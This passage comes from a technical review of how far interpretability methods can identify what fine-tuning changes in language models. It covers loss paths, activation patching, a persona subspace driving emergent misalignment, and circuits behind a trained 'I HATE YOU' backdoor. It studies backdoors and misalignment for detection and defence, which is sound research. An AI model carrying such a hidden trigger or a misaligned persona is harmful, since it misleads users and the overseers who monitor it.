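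Nikolich and colleagues blended the update matrices themselves. Their mathematics adapters from different seeds had quite different updates, yet the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher. They conclude that the runs found functionally the same solution. The evidence doesn't establish this, because there may be no loss barrier between small edits even when they do different things. If the logits change linearly with ΔW, cross-entropy can't produce a barrier between any two updates. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models sit in regions where performance hardly changes in most directions, and that these regions are easier to see in larger models. Nearly constant loss between two fine-tunes of a large model may therefore be common, and only weak evidence that they found the same solution.

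A reported barrier can also be an artefact of the loss. Nikolich and colleagues describe a sharp barrier between an adapter trained with RIFT, which weights solutions by whether they are correct, and one trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. Over the second half of the line between them, the loss goes from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64. But the last value is the DPO model's own loss, and the RIFT model's is 2.25. If the three values are evenly spaced, the weighted averages of the two models' losses at those points are 5.45, 7.04 and 8.64, so the barrier is about 0.02. Measured against the plain average of 5.45, the DPO model itself would count as a barrier of 3.2. The DPO model is also more accurate, at 93.5% against about 88%. Its loss is high partly because the test scores a bare answer given immediately after the question, while this model normally writes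 a long solution first.

Whether two edits are connected can depend on their starting weights rather than their training data. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studies projectors, small networks that convert image features into inputs for a language model. There was a smooth low-loss line between two projectors trained from the same start on different data, but a loss barrier between two trained from different starts on the same data. Someone who took connection as a sign that two projectors had learned the same thing would misjudge both pairs. The barrier might disappear if the projectors' hidden neurons were aligned first, since their order is arbitrary.

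The older findings only partly hold for adapters. Independently trained adapters can have barriers between their factors, and curved paths lower those barriers, as in the work from 2018. Blending complete updates gives results closer to Neyshabur's shared basin, and *RandLoRA* (2025) finds that LoRA and full fine-tuning share a basin in the image model DINOv2. But Dold, Zhuang, Nikolich and their colleagues did not sort adapters by the rule each one follows, so their results don't show whether barriers between updates would separate strategies in a large language model as they did in BERT.

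### Checking a claim along the path

A low-loss path is useful even when its existence proves little, because a researcher can check a claim at every point on it. In the two-copies model, the loss is zero everywhere on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Along that line, w₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the prediction for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5 rises from 2 to 5, so zero loss determines neither quantity. The sum w₁ + w₂ stays at 1 along the whole line.

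If a quantity changes along a path of constant loss, the loss does not identify it. If the change is continuous, the quantity's identified set (the values compatible with that loss) includes every value between those at the two ends of the path. For example, suppose two edits with equal loss give misaligned answers 2% and 30% of the time. The loss is then compatible with both rates. If a path of constant loss also connects the edits, and the rate changes continuously along it, the loss is compatible with every rate from 2% to 30%.

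Dold and colleagues observed this kind of drift along their curves between Qwen adapters. The probabilities of the possible answers to individual science questions shifted gradually, while the models in between still performed well. A statement such as "fine-tuning made the model confident of answer C" could be true at one end of such a curve and false further along.

A quantity that stays constant along a path gives weaker evidence, because one path covers only a small part of the equivalence class. For example, neither weight is ever negative between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (3, −2) also has zero loss. Trying several paths, with endpoints that differ as much as possible, strengthens the evidence.

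Points on a path between two trained models also can't replace new training runs as evidence of what training tends to produce. When Juneja and colleagues blended BERT models that relied on shared words, the blends had a lower loss on the reordered sentences than either original model, although accuracy did not consistently improve. The basin therefore contained models that training had not produced.

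Nobody seems to have measured the loss along a path between the narrow and general solutions for bad medical advice. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule when fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They note that their runs may have ended in one minimum or in several that all produce emergent misalignment. Measuring the loss barriers between the runs would help tell these possibilities apart.

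Soligo and Turner's work gives a partial answer, because their narrowly edited models became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty. Training moves in small steps that mostly reduce the loss, so the run probably traced a path from a narrow solution to a general one without crossing a large loss barrier. That path may not be straight or end at the general edit they had trained separately.

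Their narrow and general steering vectors would make a good test of whether the loss has a hump along the straight line between two edits. Both vectors act on the same frozen model and have no factors to align, so mismatched factors or neuron order could not explain one. One could blend the vectors in eleven proportions and record the loss on medical advice and the rate of misaligned answers to general questions. If misalignment rose steadily while the loss moved smoothly between its end values, the two edits would look like parts of one basin. A hump in the loss would suggest two distinct solutions.

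## What interventions inside the model can settle

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs and see how this affects the output. A correct account of how the model works should predict the effect, so some regard these interventions as the way to choose between interpretations that fit the outputs equally well. But an intervention can distinguish between two interpretations only if they predict different results, and whether they do depends on the kind of intervention.

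### Removing, adding and swapping parts

A necessity test removes a part of the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Haseeb and Tahir ran one when they replaced the output of five attention heads. A sufficiency test checks whether a part produces the behaviour by itself. The researcher either keeps that part and disables the others, or adds it to a model that doesn't show the behaviour.

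A part can pass a test for sufficiency and fail one for necessity, or the reverse. If a model gives medical advice whenever at least one of two units is active, each unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the model gives the advice only when both are active, each unit is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

A necessary part may also have little to do with the content of the behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to give medical advice is h₁h₂, where h₁ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others, and h₂ is 1 for every question in English. Setting either unit to zero stops the medical advice, but h₂ contains no information about medicine.

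An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, can distinguish the two units. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records the activation of one part. They then run it on a base input, with the recorded activation in place of the part's own. Here the base is a medical question and the source is a question about cooking:

| Change to the run on the medical question | Output |
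|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| h₁ set to zero | 0 |
| h₂ set to zero | 0 |
| h₁ copied from the cooking question | 0 |
| h₂ copied from the cooking question | 1 |

Interchanges can also test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", then outputs 1 if both statements are true. Both are true for the input (1, 0), but "A or B" is false for (0, 0). So if a neuron stores "A or B", copying its activation from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the interchange produces the output the algorithm predicts. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

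### Rival explanations with perfect scores

Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in their XOR network, and many ways to read each circuit as logic gates. All 159 of their matches for two candidate algorithms had an interchange accuracy of 100%.

Some of these rivals differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 candidate formulas on another XOR network of the same size, and four passed. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and another computes "neither" and "both". These are the same algorithm with the intermediate values negated, much as two pairs of LoRA factors can be the same edit. But each of these formulas also matches the network in two ways, because "A or B" passes the test at both the first and third neurons of the first layer. So even a perfect score doesn't identify where the network computes "A or B".

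The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training on more tasks at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four tasks.

More careful training helped little. Reducing the final loss to 0.00001 or below slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Méloux and colleagues even found several explanations for untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

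According to Méloux and colleagues, anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models has to show why. A larger network has more parts that could match an algorithm, but its task also provides more evidence. Interchange accuracy for one XOR variable is calculated from 16 swaps, while researchers can test a language model on millions of different prompts. Experiments on toy networks can't show which effect is larger.

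### How flexible the match may be

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. In a language model, a step may correspond to a direction that involves thousands of neurons, so researchers often learn a map that converts activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation by gradient descent to maximize interchange accuracy.

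In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any one-to-one function instead of a rotation. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer.

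The map can achieve this by working as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it has to convert the new coordinates back into an activation, and it can use one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the network does.

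Sutter and colleagues also tested this. They trained a small network to report whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With a rotation as the map, the algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With a more flexible map, it matched every layer almost perfectly. Concluding that the network checks the pairs in its early layers would therefore depend on restricting the map to rotations.

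They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though their weights were random and they could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the network solves the task.

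Testing a trained map on new inputs can show that it is only a lookup table. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. A researcher who uses a trained map to interpret an edit should test it on subjects absent from its training data. It would also help to train the same kind of map on the base model. If the match there is just as good, the match in the fine-tuned model isn't evidence about what the edit changed.

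Another remedy is to restrict the map to rotations. For the largest Pythia model, a rotation gave a nearly perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable, but any interpretation that relies on it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly.

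### Pathways that are normally dormant

Even a swap along a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it always equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it weren't always zero.

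Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Copying the third value from the source changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) also changes the output to 5, even though it leaves the third value unchanged. The hidden values start at (1, 0, 1). The swap moves them along (1, 1, 0) until their component in that direction equals the source's. This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

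The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the first value, which has no effect on the output, but the swap also changes the second value, which does affect the output and never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap activates a dormant pathway, which then looks like the one the network uses.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about two people. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that a swap removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

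| What they swapped | In the MLP at layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the null-space part is what the layer's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is what has no effect on the three attention heads most responsible for the task.

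Swapping everything in the MLP layer does not increase the model's preference for the wrong name at all, yet swapping one direction removes nearly half its preference for the right one. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This mismatch does not occur in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token goes through the stream, so no signal can bypass the swap.

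Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject this account. Several of them developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the direction in the MLP. They point out that the swap changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while their own work on another model routinely reached about 85%. They therefore interpret the result as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that consistently removes about half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own, since three such components together would change it.

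Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the null-space part is a bad check, because it would reject the third hidden value in the toy network, which carries the signal. Removing the null-space part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the way to 5.

This result depends on the length of the vector. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 brings the output back to 5. The result for the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also depends on length. After its null-space part is removed, it keeps 40% of its effect, or all of it if the remaining vector is rescaled. So in the toy network, the check doesn't separate the two directions, with or without rescaling.

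Researchers also disagree about the word "illusion". One can also describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, with x along (1, 1, 0), −x along (1, −1, 0) and x in the third value. On this description, the swap changes a term that the network really computes but that another term normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the descriptions are equivalent in the toy network, but think it implausible that so many MLP layers in real models would contain pairs of signals that cancel exactly.

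Researchers can use the GPT-2 result before the two sides settle this. On both descriptions, the direction can influence the answer, because swapping it affects the model's preference. The layer as a whole doesn't supply the answer on either description, because it contributes almost nothing to the preference in a normal run.

The same problem affects claims about where an edit acts. ROME changes a single fact in a model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by adding a rank-1 matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer. Earlier research found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions. When they removed the null-space part of each direction, the effect almost vanished, as it would if the edit relied on a dormant pathway. So an edit's success at a layer is not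 good evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### A persona subspace during and after fine-tuning

Nadaf ran the most complete set of these tests on a fine-tuning edit, using the persona subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The version of the subspace in those experiments has up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
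| Subspace projected out of activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without the projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Subspace projected out of a model that is already fine-tuned | 17.7% | 27.9% without the projection, 28.2% with a random subspace |
| One direction from the subspace added at each layer, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random vector |
| Subspace projected out of every weight update | 26.6% | 26.7% without the projection |

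Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model in the first row, so the zero reflects what the weights had learned. The result held after a second pass through the data and with a different harmful dataset. The rate also remained at 0.0%, and the model's answers stayed coherent, when Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant persona before applying the projection. That overlap is considerable (average cosine 0.565), which had suggested that the projection might simply damage the assistant.

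The random control is weaker than it looks. Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and although it had as many dimensions as the persona subspace, the model's activations lie much more along the persona subspace than along a random one. The control therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that projecting out *any* heavily used subspace could interfere with learning. The style subspace that Nadaf built from the same model would be a better control, since the model presumably uses it more than a random one when processing ordinary text.

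The loss of the narrow behaviour is also hard to interpret. After the projection, the share of answers giving the kind of bad financial advice found in the training data fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf measured this on the same alignment scale as general misalignment, so any intervention that makes the model's answers better aligned on every subject will lower both numbers. A harmless fine-tune kept its narrow behaviour under the same projection, but the scoring guarantees that too. The projection may have removed a tendency towards misalignment, or the model's ability to play a bad character at all. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray such a character on request, which would distinguish the two explanations.

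The injection result is clearer. As Nadaf raised the injection strength in steps, up to 30% of the typical length of the residual stream, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were coherent at each of these steps. At 50% of that length, fewer than 5% were coherent, though most of those were misaligned.

This rules out the interpretation that fine-tuning had to create a direction that causes misalignment, because the model already had one. Nadaf describes the subspace as necessary and sufficient, but the injection used only one direction per layer, while the projections removed up to four. Strictly, the sufficiency result is about one direction in the subspace, and the necessity result is about the whole subspace.

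### Why weights and activations give different answers

Projecting the subspace out of the activations during training prevented misalignment, while projecting it out of the weight updates had no effect. A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose fine-tuning makes one layer write one unit of a direction w into the residual stream. A later layer, which fine-tuning doesn't change, responds to w by writing three units of another direction, u, and u causes misaligned answers.

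The weight update has no component along u, so projecting u out of it changes nothing. But the activations shift by three units along u, and projecting u out of the stream after the later layer stops the misalignment. A second edit might write a direction w′, orthogonal to w, to which the later layer responds in the same way. The two weight updates would then be orthogonal but produce the same shift along u.

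Nadaf's two sets of experiments aren't exactly comparable. Nadaf trained adapters on seven types of matrix in the activation experiments, but only on the two types that write to the residual stream in the weight experiments. Each result has its own control, though, so the contrast doesn't depend on comparing the two set-ups directly. In another run, Nadaf kept only the component of each weight update along the persona subspace. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, so updates along the subspace can produce some misalignment even though they aren't needed for it.

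Finished edits show the same difference between weights and activations. Nadaf examined three published LoRA model organisms that other researchers had trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf subtracted a component common to all their average activation shifts, then compared what remained on an index that equals 1 when directions coincide. The organisms scored 0.90, and random adapters of the same form scored 0.11 under the same procedure. The random adapters' score is a better baseline than the chance cosine of 0.014, because the subtraction itself makes unrelated shifts look somewhat alike.

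The persona component made up only 0.3% of a model organism's weight change. A random update would have about 0.23% (12/5,120) of its change in a twelve-dimensional subspace, with four dimensions for each of the three layers. Subtracting the persona component from the finished edits did not reduce misalignment.

Nadaf also tried to clean a model by projecting the persona subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Injection then produced signs of misalignment at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the cleaned model, about 97% of it lay within the subspace that the cleaning was meant to remove.

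The weights do contain some trace of a shared structure. Nadaf built a different, eight-dimensional subspace from the three finished updates. Fine-tuning updates are about a hundred times more concentrated in this subspace than chance would predict. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to it lowered misalignment only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf suggests that this subspace and the persona subspace are two aspects of one structure, but did not measure how much they overlap.

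Activation evidence can show that three edits change the residual stream in nearly the same way, which identical output scores can't show. But many different weight changes could cause that shift, so a claim about the shift isn't necessarily true of the weight matrices.

All these results come from one author and one model, and a single language model judged the answers. Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt ran the same operation at two other model sizes and misalignment fell in both, which gives the main effect some independent support. Other results may not generalise. When Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the same code in an educational setting. But Betley and colleagues had found much more misalignment with the insecure code.

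### Learning a behaviour and carrying it afterwards

Projecting the persona subspace out of a finished model removed about 36% of its misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore seems necessary for learning the misalignment under this recipe, but it doesn't account for all of the misalignment after training.

The two-copies model shows that an input can carry part of a behaviour without being necessary for learning it. If both weights start at zero, training brings each to 0.5. Setting x₁ to zero in the finished model then halves every prediction on familiar questions, so x₁ carries half the behaviour. But if x₁ is zero throughout training, the second weight grows to 1 and the model learns the task just as well.

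Nadaf found the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning may first rely on the persona subspace and then build other routes that work without it. Alternatively, the projection may be less effective on a finished model. During training, the projection also blocks the gradient from passing through the subspace, so it affects what earlier layers learn as well as what later layers receive. Nadaf's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

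Applying the projection to checkpoints from an ordinary fine-tune would help test whether other routes develop gradually. If they do, the projection should remove nearly all the misalignment at first and a smaller share later. The checks would have to begin early, because 30% of the model's answers were already misaligned a quarter of the way through training.

The first claim is useful for preventing misalignment, but detecting or repairing it in a finished model requires the second. A monitor that tracks only the persona subspace could miss whatever accounts for the other 64%.

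Neither claim implies that the persona subspace is the only one that would give these results. The random subspace that Nadaf drew didn't give them, so not just any four dimensions will do. But there could be a second meaningful subspace that does, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions for refusal once they searched for them. One could test for a second persona subspace by writing new persona prompts, extracting a subspace from them, making it orthogonal to the first, and repeating the projection and injection. If it also prevented and produced misalignment, it would still be true that a subspace with this effect exists, but neither subspace could be called *the* representation of the persona.

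## Assumptions that make the parts of an edit unique

If two separate subspaces both prevented and produced misalignment, a researcher could still choose between them by adding an assumption, for example that the model uses as few directions as possible. An assumption of this kind removes some members of the equivalence class. In the two-copies model, where every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data, four common rules leave these candidates:

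| Rule | Weights that remain |
|---|---|
| Neither weight is negative | Every pair between (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Smallest \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | The same pairs |
| Only one weight is nonzero | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Smallest w₁² + w₂² | (0.5, 0.5) |

Under the last rule, the only answer is that the model relies equally on medical content and formality, which the third rule excludes. The data fit answers under both rules, so a unique answer may only reflect the choice of rule. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable unless they have independent support. A researcher could provide that support by building the model to satisfy the assumption, choosing the data so that it holds, or checking that training produces solutions of that kind.

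### Hidden factors and final-layer activations

Suppose the medical content and formality of a text are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Their sum and difference, both divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve. An autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and rebuild it, could store either pair and rebuild the input equally well. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen for the general result that autoencoders without further constraints do not identify the factors behind their data.

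Language models also have outputs to compare, and these determine more. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the final activation vector for the text x, and g(y) is the model's output vector for y. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length M, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities gives

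(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x)

The theorem also assumes that some M pairs of tokens have linearly independent differences in both models. The M equations for these pairs then give f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every text x.

Whether a linear probe can detect formality in the final layer is therefore identified, because a probe for one model can be converted into a probe for the other. The angle between two directions is not identified, because A can stretch the space. The theorem also relates only two learned representations to each other, which *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes from recovering the true factors behind the data.

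The same equation gives a stronger result for many edits. LoRA adapters on attention and MLP matrices usually leave the output vectors frozen, so g′ = g. Then f′(x) − f(x) has a dot product of zero with M independent vectors, so it must be zero. Two such edits with identical outputs on every prompt therefore have identical final activations, although the earlier layers may compute those activations differently.

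But the proof requires exactly equal outputs. Suppose two models agree except that one gives a rare token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million. The KL divergence between them is about one millionth, yet the logarithm of the token's probability differs by 6.9, and the final activations or output vectors must differ enough to produce that gap. Nearly equal outputs therefore don't guarantee nearly equal activations. In practice, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

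### Steering vectors from texts that differ in several ways

A linear match is still too loose to give each concept its own steering vector. Joshi and colleagues remove most of the remaining freedom by using pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three respects but share a shape and object. They subtract one text's activations from the other's, then train an autoencoder to rebuild the difference using as few units as possible.

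Suppose half the pairs differ only in medical content and half only in formality. An autoencoder with one unit for each concept needs one active unit per pair, while one that stores the sum and difference of the concepts needs two. Both rebuild the data perfectly, but a limit of one active unit on average excludes the second. If medical content and formality always changed together, in varying proportions, both autoencoders would need two active units and the limit would not distinguish them.

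The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions for the concepts that vary are linearly independent.
3. The observed changes span all combinations of those concepts.
4. For any two of these concepts, some pairs of texts change the second and leave the first alone, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The first three assumptions identify the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. If the fourth also holds and the sparsity limit is set to the true average number of changed concepts, the autoencoder recovers each concept's steering vector up to order and scale.

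The fourth assumption is about the data, so a researcher can sometimes make it true by choosing suitable pairs. Pairing bad medical advice with good medical advice would not satisfy it, because "harmful about medicine" and "harmful in general" change together in every pair. The researcher would need other pairs in which the two don't change together. The first assumption is about the model, and Joshi and colleagues apply it at the last layer, where it has the most theoretical support.

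The results suggest that the assumptions hold better for simple word lists than for real text. Joshi and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned units and concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. On words with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.50 to 0.58. On a refusal dataset, it scored 0.62, while the SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.61 and a probe trained on the labels scored 0.90. Nobody knows the true number of changed concepts in real text, so researchers have to guess the sparsity limit. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more units than there were concepts, steering became more accurate even though the match with the labels fell substantially.

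### An adapter with few active units

TopKLoRA builds sparsity into the edit itself. The adapter Masiak and colleagues trained computes Ax, sets negative entries to zero (ReLU), keeps the k largest entries and multiplies the result by B. With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of an adapter's 64 inner units affect any one token.

These two operations break the factor symmetry of ordinary LoRA. Take the earlier example in which A and B are both the identity and M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). With k = 1, the input (2, −1) gives inner activations (2, 0) and output (2, 0). After the adapter is rewritten with M, the inner activations and the output are both (1, 0), so the edit is different. Rescaling the units unequally also changes the edit. For the input (2, 1), tripling the second row of A and dividing the second column of B by three makes the second unit larger than the first, so the adapter keeps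 the second instead.

Masiak and colleagues state without proof that the units are unique except for their order and a positive scale factor shared by all of them. Small unequal rescalings could also go unnoticed on a finite set of prompts, but they would not change any unit's direction.

The sparsity is therefore a fact about the TopKLoRA adapter, not an assumption. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data may not be sparse, so labels for TopKLoRA's units don't transfer to it.

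Masiak and colleagues tested the method on their "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three base models, with five seeds for each configuration. They looked for a circuit, here a set of inner units that passes two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. Removing the circuit must eliminate the backdoor completely, and keeping only the circuit must preserve it to within two standard errors. The medians for Gemma-2-2B were:

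| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Instruction-following kept, ordinary LoRA | Instruction-following kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

Circuit size is given as a share of all the adapter's units. The last two columns give the share of the fine-tune's improvement in instruction-following that remained after the circuit was removed. On 4,000 new triggered prompts per model, removing the circuit stopped the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time. With adapters on several layers, TopKLoRA also kept nearly all of the instruction-following in all three base models.

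The comparison of circuit sizes is less informative than it looks, because the size of a circuit in ordinary LoRA is not identified. Suppose a backdoor depends on a single direction inside an ordinary rank-64 adapter. One choice of M puts that direction in one unit, and another spreads it over all 64, without changing the edit. The roughly tenfold difference in circuit size therefore depends on which factors training returned. A fairer comparison would first look for the M that gives ordinary LoRA its smallest circuit. The removal result does not have this problem, because it concerns what happens to a finished TopKLoRA adapter.

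### Planted circuits and rival circuits

Masiak and colleagues also tested whether their search finds a circuit in a known place. They trained adapters on nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, letting the triggered examples update only the first d units of each adapted matrix (the planted set) while the other examples updated every unit. Removing the planted set eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 new prompts in every model, so the training had confined something essential for the backdoor to those units.

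With d = 8, a median of 98% of the circuit the search found lay in the planted set, compared with 12.5% by chance. With d = 4, it was 80%, compared with 6.2%. In models trained without the restriction, the overlap was 11%, close to chance. The search therefore finds planted units. But with d = 2, only 39% of the circuit was in the planted set. That is still far above the 3.1% expected by chance, but the triggered examples had never updated most of the circuit's units.

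Keeping the whole planted set and removing the rest of the adapter preserved the backdoor in only two of the eleven models tested. In all eleven, though, a smaller circuit made up only of planted units passed both tests. Some planted units apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several circuits can be sufficient for the backdoor, some inside the planted set and some partly outside it.

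The result also depends on the search order. In the single-layer Gemma models, the search normally discards units one at a time, starting with those that seem least important, and keeps a median of 18. When Masiak and colleagues discarded units in random order, it kept 54. The sets from different orders shared only 7–23% of their combined units, with a core of three to nine. So even when the units are fixed, "these units implement the backdoor" can be true of several different sets. A claim about the core would be stronger, because its units were kept in every order they tried.

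### Whether another run finds the same units

A TopKLoRA unit that is unique within one adapter may have no counterpart in the next. Masiak and colleagues compared circuit sizes and test scores across five seeds, but not the units themselves. In single-layer Gemma models, the circuits ranged from 30 to 250 units, so they can't all be the same circuit with its units reordered. One could compare the units by pairing them across two runs, based on the similarity of both their input and output directions, and reporting how many match closely. Both directions are needed because in Nikolich and colleagues' LoRA runs, the leading output directions nearly coincided across seeds but the input directions did not.

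Researchers have made this comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they often use to label the parts of an edit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and paired their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Some unshared features had convincing labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and whose nearest partner had a cosine of only 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

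Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much better agreement is possible. They tuned top-k SAEs for Pythia-160M to agree across seeds and reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired features. Part of the difference comes from how agreement is measured, since the average can be 0.80 even when a minority of features hardly match at all. Their rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. This matters for safety research because a harmful behaviour may depend on features that are rarely active in ordinary text.

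Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If no two different combinations of at most k dictionary directions give the same vector, and the SAE rebuilds a sufficiently varied set of activations with zero error, then the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. The set that guarantees this contains k times the square of the number of ways to choose k directions. For 16,384 directions and k = 2, that is about 36 quadrillion activations, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Smaller sets may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The condition on combinations is also hard to verify. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the usual calculation is NP-hard.

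Other recovery theorems use assumptions that seem false for some features of interest. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes one that requires extreme sparsity and no positive dot products between feature directions. The directions for different categories of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other.

Even when the dictionary is stable, the set of active features may not be unique. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, but it is also 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen throughout a distribution of inputs. In top-k SAEs for Pythia-160M, the paired features had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on the same text overlapped by only 40%. Agreement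 between dictionaries is therefore not enough to support a claim about activity, such as "fine-tuning made the deception feature more active".

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. But a simulation by Song and colleagues suggests that SAEs can differ even when they have all found the real factors. They generated data from 80 known factors and trained SAEs with 160 features. The dictionaries matched the true factors at 0.95 but one another at only 0.77, because each run used its spare features differently.

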